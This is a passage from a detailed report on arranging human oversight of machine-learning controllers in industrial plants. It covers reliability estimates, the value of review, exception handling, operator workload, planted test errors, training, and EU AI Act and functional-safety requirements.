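Conservative methods can also allow for doubt about whether the trials are independent. Salako and Zhao assigned a 5% probability to successes and failures coming in clusters. As failure-free trials accumulated, confidence in the machine rose to a peak and then fell towards zero.

As a simplified example, suppose an assessor thinks there is a 60% chance that a machine is good and fails once in 20,000 trials, and a 35% chance that it is bad and fails once in 2,000. The assessor gives the remaining 5% to the possibility that the machine is bad but its failures never appear in the record, perhaps because a faulty meter hides them.

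| Clean trials | Confidence that the machine is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 87% |
| 50,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 7% |

The first 10,000 trials without a recorded failure nearly rule out a bad machine whose failures are visible. But even a good machine should fail about five times in 100,000 trials, so a record of that length with no failures suggests that nobody is seeing them. The waterworks that recorded only the water it delivered had this problem.

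This result depends on assuming that every machine fails sometimes. If the assessor allows some chance that the software has no faults, that could explain a long clean record, and Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which the effect is much weaker. Few engineers would claim that a learned forecast has no faults, but they might reasonably claim it for a simple interlock.

These methods can be used more modestly, to predict a shorter period. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of the Airbus A320 family, which had made more than 62 million flights, while test flights before certification might number only a thousand. No regulator could get evidence in advance for a whole lifetime of flights, but the evidence might be enough for the first six months with a few aircraft. If those months pass without a failure, they add to the evidence for the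 next six.

A machine that fails on average once in 100,000 hours has a 96% chance of running for six months without failure, but a 42% chance of doing so for ten years. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) work out worst-case values for the chance that software will run without failure in future. A plant could use such a method to reduce review for six months at a time, as long as it doesn't retrain the model during that period.

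### What one review is worth

A failure rate alone doesn't tell a plant whether to review a decision. The net value of one review is:

V = p·d·L − r − (1 − p)·f·K

Here p is the chance that the decision is harmful, and d is the chance that the reviewer stops a harmful decision. L is the loss she avoids by stopping it, and r is the cost of the review. The last term covers the harm that reviewers do, as the buyers did when they overrode the spare-parts tool on older products, where f is the chance that the reviewer spoils a good decision and K is the resulting cost.

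*Human versus automation in responding to failures* uses the same kind of reasoning to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It weighs each one's misses and false alarms by how serious their consequences are and how likely a failure is.

Suppose one decision in 1,000 is harmful, each review costs $20 to carry out, and the reviewer spoils 2% of good decisions, at a loss of $3,000 each. A review then costs about $80 on average, including the losses from spoiled decisions.

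| Chance of stopping a harmful decision | Loss avoided each time | Expected benefit per review | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $200,000 | $100 | +$20 |
| 30% | $200,000 | $60 | −$20 |
| 30% | $2 million | $600 | +$520 |

The second row could describe the same plant after a year of good decisions. As the experiments on trust suggest, the operator may check less carefully and stop only 30% of the harmful decisions. Each review now costs $20 more than it saves, so the plant would save money by ending review. But the machine still makes one harmful decision in 1,000. Without review, harmful decisions cost an average of $200 per decision the machine makes. With a careful reviewer, the total was $180, including the cost of her work and her mistakes.

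The plant should therefore find out what restoring the operator's attention would cost before it ends the reviews. With one decision an hour, careful review is worth about $175,000 a year more than no review. If training or a lighter workload costs less than that and brings detection back to 50%, the plant should pay for it. If a failure would cost $2 million, even an inattentive reviewer is worth keeping.

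Most of the $80 comes from spoiled decisions. If the reviewer spoiled only 1% of good decisions, review would gain about $10 even at 30% detection. But detection and spoiling are linked, because a reviewer who steps in at the slightest doubt will catch more bad decisions and spoil more good ones.

### How long a record the plant needs

The formula also gives the failure rate at which review stops being worth its cost. A cautious plant could keep reviewing until the upper bound from the rule of three falls below that rate. With the same costs, 50% detection and independent hourly decisions, it would need these clean records:

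| Loss avoided | Review breaks even at | Clean record needed |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 8 in 10,000 | 5 months |
| $2 million | 8 in 100,000 | 4.3 years |
| $20 million | 8 in a million | 43 years |

A few months of good decisions can justify dropping review where mistakes do little damage. Where mistakes do serious damage, the plant would need a longer record than most models build up before they are replaced.

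This test has the same weakness as the accountant's reasoning. If detection falls from 50% to 30%, the record needed in the first row shrinks from five months to about three, so the plant would stop reviewing sooner because its reviewer had become worse.

The record must also count the machine's proposals as they stood before anyone corrected them. Suppose the operator stops half of the harmful decisions and nobody logs her corrections. Only the other half can then cause recorded harm, so a record with no harm in n decisions supports a bound of 6/n on the rate of harmful decisions instead of 3/n. Zhao and colleagues warn against judging a self-driving car by how rarely its safety driver takes over, because drivers may notice fewer dangers as the car improves.

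An average failure rate can hide the decisions that most need review. Suppose 2% of decisions are made in unusual conditions, and 3% of those are harmful. If the overall rate is still one in 1,000, only about 4 in 10,000 ordinary decisions are harmful. If reviewers catch 30% of harmful decisions, each review gains about $1,700 on average in unusual conditions and loses about $55 in ordinary ones. Averaged over all decisions, this is the same $20 loss per review as before, so a plant that looked only at the average would drop its most valuable reviews along with the rest.

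The loss L is also hard to estimate. If an overflow floods the neighbours' homes, the company's own bill may be much smaller than the total damage, and a calculation based on that bill will favour too little review.

A plant also can't read d and f directly from its logs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned move or intervenes. If the car brakes and nothing happens, that doesn't prove it had to brake. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and the answer depends on their simulation. A plant has the same problem when an operator cuts a pump's output and no overflow follows.

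Salako and Muhammad found that a log without enough detail can make even a deliberately cautious assessment dangerously optimistic. Their invented example has 50,000 decisions, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A coarser log would show only that there were four errors. At the prices used here, those could cost anywhere from $12,000, if all four were needless interventions, to $800,000, if all four were missed dangers.

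## How can the remaining review be arranged so that it works?

A plant that keeps some human review has to decide what the reviewer will look at, because a reviewer who gives every decision equal attention has little left for the few that matter. Plants can use a reviewer's time in five main ways, and each catches different errors.

| Arrangement | Errors it catches | Errors it misses | Where it is possible |
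|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | Proposals that conflict with something the operator knows, such as a cancelled batch | Plausible mistakes, especially once approval becomes routine | A few decisions an hour, on a process that can wait |
| Reviewing exceptions | Proposals that software can recognise as unusual or risky | Mistakes that look normal in the data | Decisions minutes apart, or faster ones if a fallback controller can act meanwhile |
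| Sampling at random | Frequent mistakes of any kind | Rare mistakes, and harm done before the audit | Any speed, from logs |
| Reviewing each retrained model before release | Faults that appear in tests on past or simulated events | Failures in conditions nobody tested | Any speed, if models change seldom enough |
| Reviewing limits and objectives at intervals | Missing costs, outdated limits, wrong priorities | Single bad decisions and sudden faults | Any speed |

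Approving actions and reviewing exceptions both depend on how fast a person can respond. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 12 papers, cites about 27 seconds for drivers of automated cars to recover from another task before taking over. That is already too long for a pressure surge, and understanding a plant in trouble takes longer. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) reports that people can need ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis.

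Random sampling works however fast the system makes decisions, but it finds only common errors. Suppose a plant has 200 control loops and a learned system that gives each one a new setpoint every five minutes. The system makes 57,600 decisions a day, and an engineer audits 20 of each day's decisions. If a drifting sensor makes 2% of the decisions wrong, a week's sample has a 94% chance of including at least one error. If only one decision in 10,000 is wrong, the engineer will find one about every 500 days. The sample is still worth taking because it can reveal common errors that the exception rules miss. Drawing half of it from unusual operating conditions would make it more useful.

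Reviewing each retrained model is a good substitute for reviewing its decisions only if there are few models. Liveline's 200 pairs of models, each retrained 3.2 times a quarter, produce about 49 candidates a week, of which about 38 pass the automatic tests. An engineer who spent an hour on each of those 38 would need almost the whole week. She could save time by looking only at the cases where the old and new models disagree most and at a fixed set of past emergencies.

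A periodic review of limits and objectives can correct errors that recur in thousands of decisions. If operators raise the forecast every evening, as they did in California, reviewers should ask which cost or reserve the software leaves out.

No single person can do all of this. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into three layers. In real-time oversight, people correct individual outputs. In systemic oversight, developers and others look for patterns and redesign or retrain the system. In compliance oversight, someone enforces legal and contractual duties. The paper applies its template for documenting these roles to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the template revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. These were exercises on paper, and none involved an industrial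 plant, so they are evidence that the template can expose unclear roles but not that the resulting oversight catches errors.

### Choosing the exceptions

One way to choose exceptions is by model uncertainty. A forecasting model can output a range as well as a single number, or engineers can train several models and compare their answers. A demand forecast of 180 m³ with a likely range of 170 to 190 probably needs no review, but one with a range of 120 to 240 does need it, because demand 60 m³ above the forecast could take a tank holding 100 m³ down to its lower limit of 40. Low uncertainty doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, since several models trained on the same mild winters may agree closely about a severe cold snap and all be wrong.

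Software can also flag unfamiliar inputs by measuring how far the current readings are from the training data. It should check combinations as well as single values. A grid operator's records may include many cold days and many holidays but almost no severe cold on a holiday weekend, as was the case before Winter Storm Elliott. This check fails when the inputs look ordinary but their meaning has changed. During the French lockdown, for example, "Tuesday" was still a familiar input, but it no longer implied the usual Tuesday demand for electricity.

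A large change is easier to detect, since software only has to compare the proposal with the present setpoint or with the fallback controller's choice. This comparison catches abrupt mistakes but not gradual ones. A policy that raises a flow by 1% every five minutes never makes a large change but doubles the flow in under six hours. Comparing each setpoint with its value several hours earlier would catch the gradual increase.

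The severity of an error matters as much as its likelihood. A proposal with a 1% chance of a €500 mistake has an expected loss of €5, while one with a 0.1% chance of a €100,000 mistake has an expected loss of €100. The operator should see the second proposal first, even though it is less likely to be wrong.

None of these rules can detect that a factory has cancelled a batch if the news came by phone. Operators therefore need a way to raise exceptions themselves and to correct the forecast before the optimiser uses it.

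Engineers also have to decide what the equipment does until someone answers an exception. Holding the present setpoint can do harm, even though it seems cautious. In the earlier tank example, the plant could wait an hour before raising output for the peak and still keep the tank within its limits. If it waited two hours, the stock would fall to 20 m³, half the permitted minimum, by the end of hour 4. That exception needs a one-hour deadline and a rule for what happens if nobody has answered by then.

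### Learning to defer

These rules take no account of whether a person would do better than the machine. In learning to defer, developers train a model to pass a case to a person when the person is likely to make the better decision. The training looks for the rule that minimises the total loss over past cases:

Σ [ (1 − r) M + r (H + k) ]

The model should pass a case to a person only when the expected loss from the person's decision, plus the loss caused by asking, is less than the expected loss from the model's own decision.

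Suppose asking the operator costs €10. On hot afternoons, the machine's errors cost €60 on average and the operator's errors cost €55. Asking her would reduce the cost of errors by only €5, so the machine should keep those cases. When a factory has a large batch due, the machine's errors cost €200 because the factory often changes its plans. The operator's errors cost only €40 because she can phone to check, so those cases should go to her.

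Developers can train the decision model together with the rule that passes cases to a person. The model can then specialise in the cases it keeps, and can get worse at the others without harming the overall result. Removing the person later is therefore risky, because the model may never have learned to handle the cases that person handled.

The right training data would be hard to collect in a control room. Its logs usually contain an operator's own decision only when she chose to intervene, so they provide little evidence of how she would do on other cases. For a fair comparison, operators would have to enter their own forecasts for a random selection of cases before seeing the machine's.

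The rule also depends on the operator staying as good as she was when developers collected the data. If she no longer schedules pumps herself, she may lose the advantage that made deferring to her worthwhile. Because the rule is a learned model, distribution shift can cause errors in it and in the model it supervises at the same time. Learning to defer therefore seems better suited to frequent decisions with measurable results, such as demand forecasts, than to rare emergencies. Fixed rules should send the dangerous cases to a person or a fallback controller.

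### How many exceptions an operator can handle

In the plant with 200 loops, sending the operator 1% of the 2,400 hourly decisions would give her 24 exceptions an hour. The nearest benchmark comes from alarm management. ABB's *A simple way to know if your alarm management system is doing its job well* gives a rule of thumb of six alarms per operator hour, which it describes as a simplified guideline from ISA-18.2, a standard for the process industries. By that benchmark, the plant could send her only 0.25% of the decisions.

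The benchmark is reasonably consistent with other guidance. Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, describes one alarm every ten minutes as likely to be acceptable and two as the "maximum manageable". EEMUA 191, an industry guide, and the international standard IEC 62682 suggest the same long-term maximum as ISA-18.2, 12 alarms an hour. Even at that maximum, the operator could handle only 0.5% of the decisions.

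The operator's ordinary alarms count toward the same allowance. If she already gets four an hour, that leaves room for two exceptions an hour, or about 0.08% of the decisions.

According to Chemical Engineering, the committees based these limits largely on the practical experience of their member companies. The limits were also set for alarms, which may take less time to handle than a model's proposal. Honeywell (2005) cites evidence that an operator needs about a minute per alarm during a burst. If she needs five minutes to judge a proposed setpoint, six proposals an hour take up half of her time, and if she needs ten, they take up all of it. Six an hour is therefore better treated as a maximum than as a target.

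Even when the average workload is acceptable, exceptions can also arrive faster than the operator can review them. Suppose a storm causes exceptions in 10% of the loops at once, giving her 20 to review in five minutes. Even at a minute each, they would take her 20 minutes, and by then the system would have made four more rounds of decisions. Chemical Engineering says an alarm flood starts when more than ten new alarms arrive in ten minutes, and warns that operators are likely to miss important ones during it. If one bad weather forecast caused all 20 exceptions, the software should show her that forecast once. If they have separate causes, the plant needs to cap the number sent to her and have fallback controllers take over the remaining loops.

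### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

Even a good exception rule sends the operator mostly harmless cases. If one decision in 10,000 is bad, the plant makes about six bad decisions a day. If the rule flags 144 decisions a day and catches half of the bad ones, the operator reviews three bad decisions and 141 good ones, so only about 2% are bad.

Airport security screeners have a similar problem, because very few bags contain a weapon. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people missed a larger share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. When targets were rare, people answered "nothing there" sooner and looked at fewer objects in each image.

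Many airports therefore insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. This makes targets more frequent, gives screeners feedback and measures their performance, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes four experiments on whether planted targets also help people find real ones. The experiments tested planted targets scattered among ordinary images, then examined what caused the benefit, whether it extended to targets that looked different, and whether it depended on feedback.

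A plant could copy the method by inserting false proposals into the operator's list. Adding twelve a day would raise the share of bad proposals from 2% to about 10% and give the operator one more proposal to review every two hours. The software would have to prevent the false proposals from changing the valve settings, tell the operator that each one was false after they responded to it, and stop inserting them when the plant was having problems.

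Planted errors would also help to estimate the chance that a reviewer stops a harmful decision. The value of review depends on this chance, which can't be measured from ordinary logs. With 360 planted errors a month and a detection rate of 70%, the estimate would be accurate to within about five percentage points, but it would apply only to the kinds of error that engineers thought to plant. The benefit found in baggage screening may not carry over to a plant, because screeners search for objects in a picture while operators judge numbers that change over time. A plant should therefore test for the benefit before relying on it.

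### Training with failures

Trainers can also expose operators to the machine's errors before the operators start work. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automatic aid that raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults during training.

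In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to notice the fault before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced missed faults in training. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the first group's rate fell to 22.2%, while the second group's stayed at 18.2%. It seems that most of the first group learned from one real failure what they had not learned from the warning, although these percentages are rough because each group had only about ten people.

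The training did not protect students from a different kind of error. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. On earlier faults, the students who caught the error had checked 89% of the relevant readings on average, compared with 49% for those who missed it. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite training, in which people experienced wrong diagnoses. The people trained this way then checked diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful when the aid was silent.

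A plant should therefore rehearse each kind of failure separately, including missed alarms, wrong diagnoses and bad setpoints. It should not expect this to solve the problem, because Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. They also concluded that this bias can affect teams as well as individuals, so a second reviewer may not help much either.

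### Practising by hand

Operators also need to keep the skills they would use after taking over. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, taught 240 engineering students to start up a simulated wastewater plant. A week later, some started it four more times with the manual, some did so once as a test without help, some rehearsed the steps in written exercises, and the rest got no refresher. All the students then had to start the plant again without help, and the table shows what share of the possible mistakes each group made.

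| Start-up task | Practice | Skill test | Written rehearsal | No refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence of steps | 26% | 39% | 42% | 53% |
| Steps that depend on plant conditions | 35% | 60% | 60% | 67% |
| Two sequences at once | 35% | 48% | 43% | 64% |

Skill faded quickly without a refresher. On the fixed sequence, the group that had no refresher made 11% of the possible mistakes at the end of training and 53% at the retest. The practice group had the lowest error rate on every task, but not all the differences are reliable. On the steps that depended on conditions, the three refreshers together did not significantly reduce mistakes, although practice did significantly better than the skill test. The practice group also started the plant four times and the skill-test group only once, so the amount of repetition may matter more than the method.

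The students were beginners who had learned the task in two hours. An experienced operator would probably forget less in a few weeks, but may go years without using the skill. A waterworks could ask each operator to schedule the pumps by hand for one shift a month while fixed limits and the shutdown system stay active. The waterworks would lose some of the machine's savings during those shifts, but operators would practise the planning that the study of airline pilots found most likely to fade.

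### Explanations

Designers often try to help reviewers by explaining the machine's proposals. *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* (Apak, 2026) compared a display of warnings and error codes with one that also showed causes, confidence cues and recommended actions. The study reports steadier trust and better situation awareness with the explanations. But only three press-line operators took part, and the paper gives neither their scores nor a statistical test. The operators also saw the same four faults with both displays, so they may have recognised them the second time.

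The broader evidence gives little reason to rely on explanations. Gaube and colleagues conclude from earlier research that explanations and transparency don't guarantee that people understand a system or intervene reliably. In the spacecraft experiment, for instance, a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to reject it, so better access to information would not have helped them.

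An explanation is probably most useful when the operator can check it. If the explanation is "Demand will reach 180 m³ because the factory starts a batch at two o'clock", she can ask the factory whether that batch is planned. She can't do the same with a chart showing that the model gave 40% of its weight to the time of day. A forecast range can also help if engineers record how often demand falls within it, because she can then learn whether the ranges are reliable.

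### Widening authority and taking it back

Plants such as Yokkaichi gave a learned policy more authority in stages, from advice to direct control. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) proposes setting authority by risk instead. AI could act alone on low-risk tasks, make proposals under supervision on moderate-risk ones, and serve only as a support tool on high-risk ones. The proposal is conceptual and doesn't cover what to do when a system's performance changes. A plant could use risk to cap a model's authority, and the model's track record to decide how much authority it has within that cap.

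The plant should write down the conditions for reducing authority before it grants any, while nobody yet has a saving to defend. For the plant with 200 loops, they might look like this:

| Trigger | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A learned setpoint leads to a safety shutdown | Fallback controllers take over | Software, at once |
| Inputs are far outside the training data | Fallback controllers take over the affected loops | Software, at once |
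| The operator doubts the model | Fallback controllers take over the loops she chooses | The operator, without asking anyone |
| Demand exceeds the forecast's 80th percentile in 12 of 24 hours | The operator approves the daily schedule until engineers find the cause | The process engineer |
| Engineers change the model or the equipment | The new version only gives advice for a trial period | The process engineer |
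| Reviewers miss too many planted errors | Tighter limits for the model and fewer loops per operator | The operations manager |

A trigger has to catch bad forecasts without going off constantly. If the forecast is sound and its hourly errors are independent, demand will exceed the 80th percentile in 12 or more of 24 hours on about one day in 1,000. A trigger set at 10 or more hours would go off by chance on about one day in 80. Real errors tend to come in runs, so the plant should test the trigger on past data before choosing a number.

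A plant that returns to requiring approval has to fall back to a simpler controller or have the operator approve something slower, such as the daily schedule, because she can't approve 2,400 setpoints an hour. If she has missed planted errors, requiring more approvals is the wrong response, since they would add to the workload that may have caused the misses.

Taking authority away from the model should be easier than granting it. A written right to switch the model off would avoid delays like those caused by the phone calls at Yokkaichi. Restoring authority can wait until an engineer has explained what went wrong. The production manager should not decide alone to restore it, because she may be judged on the output that the model increases.

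Some researchers would also adjust the work to the operator's condition, for example by assigning fewer tasks when sensors detect fatigue. But Pereira and colleagues found no publicly documented and validated system that combines live monitoring of workers, adaptive decisions about their work and feedback from them. A plant could start with simpler information, such as how many hours the operator has worked and how many alarms she has open.

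A log of overrides provides much of the evidence for these decisions. For the cancelled batch, it might record that the model forecast 180 m³, the operator entered 100 because the factory had phoned, and actual demand was 104. The model's forecast was off by 76 m³ and hers by 4. After a few months, engineers can compare overrides by reason. If changes based on phone calls improve the forecast but changes made because a number "looked odd" make it worse, operators can stop making the second kind. Scores for setpoints deserve less weight because they rely on simulated alternatives.

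Managers should be careful about using the scores to judge individuals. Johnsen and Park recommend learning from aviation's "just culture", in which staff aren't punished for decisions that fit their training and experience, although gross negligence still has consequences. If a plant scores only overrides, an operator can best protect her record by accepting whatever the machine proposes. The log should therefore include a sample of accepted proposals, scored in the same way.

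## What do laws, standards and official guidance require?

Plants still choose most of their human oversight arrangements themselves. The official guidance written for industrial control systems is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it will cover fewer of these systems than one might expect.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

In joint guidance published on 3 December 2025, CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies recommend different human checks for models that advise and models that act. If a model only advises, operators and engineers can put its recommendations through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. A model's proposal to replace a bearing would then need the same approval as a mechanic's.

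The agencies are more cautious about models that control equipment directly, because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". They advise plants to limit such control unless a human is in the loop. Where a model changes the control logic, they recommend adding points where a person has to intervene. A safety threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change in the state of the process could trigger the intervention.

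The right threshold depends on how fast the process changes. Suppose the tank from the earlier example is gaining 50 m³ an hour because output is 150 m³/h and demand is 100 m³/h. A call at 190 m³ is too late, as the earlier calculation showed. The operator has to make the largest permitted cut, to 120 m³/h, by the time the tank holds 180 m³. If she needs ten minutes to understand the problem and respond, the software has to call her at about 170 m³.

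Plants should also set thresholds for returning to control without AI, such as a minimum level of model performance. The agencies want plants to plan how to bypass or replace the model so that conventional automation or manual control can take over, and to include this plan in their safety and emergency procedures.

Manual control is an option only if operators can still run the process themselves. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails, or miss a critical problem because the model missed it. They recommend training staff to check the model against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. They also argue that human oversight keeps people trained for emergencies. This seems doubtful when operators only approve the model's actions in advance, because approving a pumping schedule doesn't give them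 practice in making one. In the wastewater experiment, the students who practised the start-up itself made the fewest mistakes.

The agencies advise that models keep being updated with new plant data. Updates can make a model more accurate, but each one replaces a model whose track record might have justified less review.

Both worked examples in the guidance are about predictive maintenance, where the model controls nothing, so the guidance offers only general advice to a plant that uses a learned policy. It is also voluntary, though a plant can make parts of it binding on a supplier by contract. The agencies suggest terms that let the operator switch AI features off, and they want vendors to disclose any sign that a model can give bad advice or take the wrong action.

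### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets oversight duties only for high-risk systems. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If a European waterworks buys a machine-learning controller, the supplier is the provider and the waterworks is the deployer.

The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse any output, and to bring the system to a safe stop with a button or similar procedure. The provider must enable them to stay aware of automation bias.

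A plant's safe state needs some thought, because cutting power to a pump could leave a town without water. A waterworks might therefore need a stop button that halts the learned policy and switches the pump to the fallback controller.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight to match a system's risks, autonomy and context, so supervision with a power of veto can be enough. It requires human confirmation before action only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must normally confirm each match.

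According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer of a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. At Yokkaichi, some operators phoned to ask if they could stop the policy. A European plant with a high-risk system would have to give its overseers that authority from the start.

A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. An employer must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. An employer that followed the renewable-energy practitioner's advice not to mention that a system is AI would therefore break the law if the system were high-risk.

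Deployers must keep automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is short for a plant whose worst failures come in rare conditions. For example, a waterworks that deleted its logs after six months would start each winter with no record of how the model behaved during the previous winter.

### Which industrial systems are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. It can be a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, or in a few other kinds of critical infrastructure, where failures could endanger people's lives and health on a large scale, according to Recital 55. It can also be a product that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, or a safety component of such a product, such as pressure equipment.

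Most industrial cases therefore depend on the meaning of "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition in July 2026. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system does not count if it is used only to optimise performance, automate work or control quality and has no bearing on safety. If its failure would endanger health and safety, it counts whatever the supplier calls it.

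A learned policy that chooses when a waterworks pump runs is probably not a safety component if separate equipment stops the pump before the tank overflows and the town has enough water in reserve. A bad schedule would then mostly waste electricity. If the policy also sets the chlorine dose and nothing else would catch an overdose, it probably is a safety component, because its failure could poison people.

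The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives draft examples, including these:

| AI system | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor for monitoring water pressure | Yes | A safety component in the supply of drinking water |
| Prediction of sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Yes | A safety component in the supply of drinking water |
| Anomaly detection that supports decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Yes | Supports decisions about critical functions |
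| Anomaly detection whose results a grid operator checks | No | Only adds to the operator's information |
| Demand forecast for optimising a grid | No | Core safety functions are separate |
| Forecast of grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes, supervised by a person | No | No direct link to potential harm |

The Commission's examples for water, gas, heating and electricity don't include a machine-learning system that controls pumps or valves. The nearest comparison is from road traffic, where the Commission treats a system that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not one that only analyses traffic flow. This suggests that direct control matters when a bad command can hurt someone.

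The two kinds of anomaly detection are hard to tell apart, since both inform a person who makes the decision. The draft's reasoning also seems circular. It places one kind outside the high-risk category partly because an operator checks its results, but this classification exempts it from the oversight duties that would help make the operator's check effective.

The imbalance forecast is the most debatable exclusion. The Commission accepts that a fault in it could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply. A power cut in severe cold can endanger lives, so the forecast arguably meets the amended definition. The counterargument is that other safeguards and decisions come between a forecast and a power cut. During Winter Storm Elliott, for example, generator failures did more damage than forecast errors.

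McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's analysis of the draft guidelines, calls the infrastructure category "a narrow gateway". The examples in the draft may still change. The Commission consulted on the draft from 19 May to 23 June 2026, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). Even final guidelines don't bind the courts.

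One duty still applies to an ordinary optimiser, because providers and deployers of any AI system must take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who work with it. Since the Omnibus, they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of literacy.

### Later deadlines, and an exemption for older systems

The European Union postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The dates now depend on the kind of system:

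| System | Source of the oversight rules | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in water, gas, heating or electricity supply | AI Act, including Articles 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of pressure equipment and some other products | AI Act, including Articles 14 and 26 | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk safety component of machinery | New requirements under the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
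| Optimiser that is not a safety component | No high-risk oversight duties | None |

Systems already on the market or in service before the relevant date stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. A supplier that has lawfully sold one unit of a model by then can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, which could affect city-run waterworks.

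The Omnibus's preamble explains that a significant change in design ends the exemption, but its explanation doesn't mention retraining, so it is unclear whether retraining counts. A supplier could argue that a model with new parameters has the same design. But a model's parameters determine its setpoints, so two versions with the same design can run a plant differently. If retraining never counted, a factory could replace its models every five weeks and stay exempt indefinitely.

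### Machinery

The Omnibus moved machinery, such as industrial presses and robots, to a part of the AI Act where most of the high-risk rules don't apply directly. Under the original Act, a manufacturer would have had to meet both those rules and the Machinery Regulation for a high-risk safety component. The Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027 and replaces an older directive on the safety of machines sold in the EU.

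EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, explains that manufacturers should in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Instead, the Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's design requirements, including Article 14, as well as its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028, about a year and a half after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply.

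In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation requires that a machine whose behaviour can evolve stay within its defined task and space, and that people be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe. It also requires an outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour.

But the list of rules that the Commission must carry over doesn't include Article 26. A factory may therefore have a press with a good stop function but no duty under the AI Act to assign a competent overseer with the authority and support to use it. Workplace-safety law still applies, but protection will depend more on how the manufacturer designs the press than it would at a waterworks.

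### Functional-safety standards

Standards for equipment that prevents accidents existed long before the AI Act. The general standard, IEC 61508, sets the safety integrity levels described earlier, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries.

Engineers first work out what could go wrong, how often and with what consequences. They then decide how much each safety function must reduce the risk, which determines its safety integrity level and the failure rate it must not exceed. They specify exactly what the function must do, test it against that specification and have independent people assess it. During operation, they repeat the tests at intervals and examine the possible effects of any change before making it.

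Learned models are hard to fit into this procedure because engineers can't write down the correct response to every combination of readings. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at the top three of its four levels. CISA and its partners also warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards required for critical infrastructure.

A plant can still use a learned policy for ordinary control if separate equipment provides the protection. But the policy affects the safety calculation, which assumes that the process will approach its limit no more than a certain number of times in a given period. Retraining the policy could break that assumption, so the plant has to check it after each retraining or use fixed limits that keep it true for any version of the policy.

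In risk calculations, engineers commonly assume that a trained operator with a clear alarm and enough time reduces a risk by a factor of ten at most. The assumed reduction should be smaller for an operator who has to notice a plausible but wrong setpoint without an alarm.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have begun to address AI directly. Their *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) describes three uses: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that protects equipment controlled by AI, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. Most plants with learned controllers have chosen the second. Because the document is a technical report, it describes methods and risks but does not set requirements.

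A successor, TS 22440, is meant to go further. Its first part, which ISO/IEC registered as a project in May 2024, is titled "Requirements". The second part gives guidance on the same three uses, according to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal*, and the third gives examples. Voting on a committee draft of the third part closed on 11 April 2026, so more stages remained before publication. Until the series is finished, assessors have little agreed procedure for judging AI inside a safety function.

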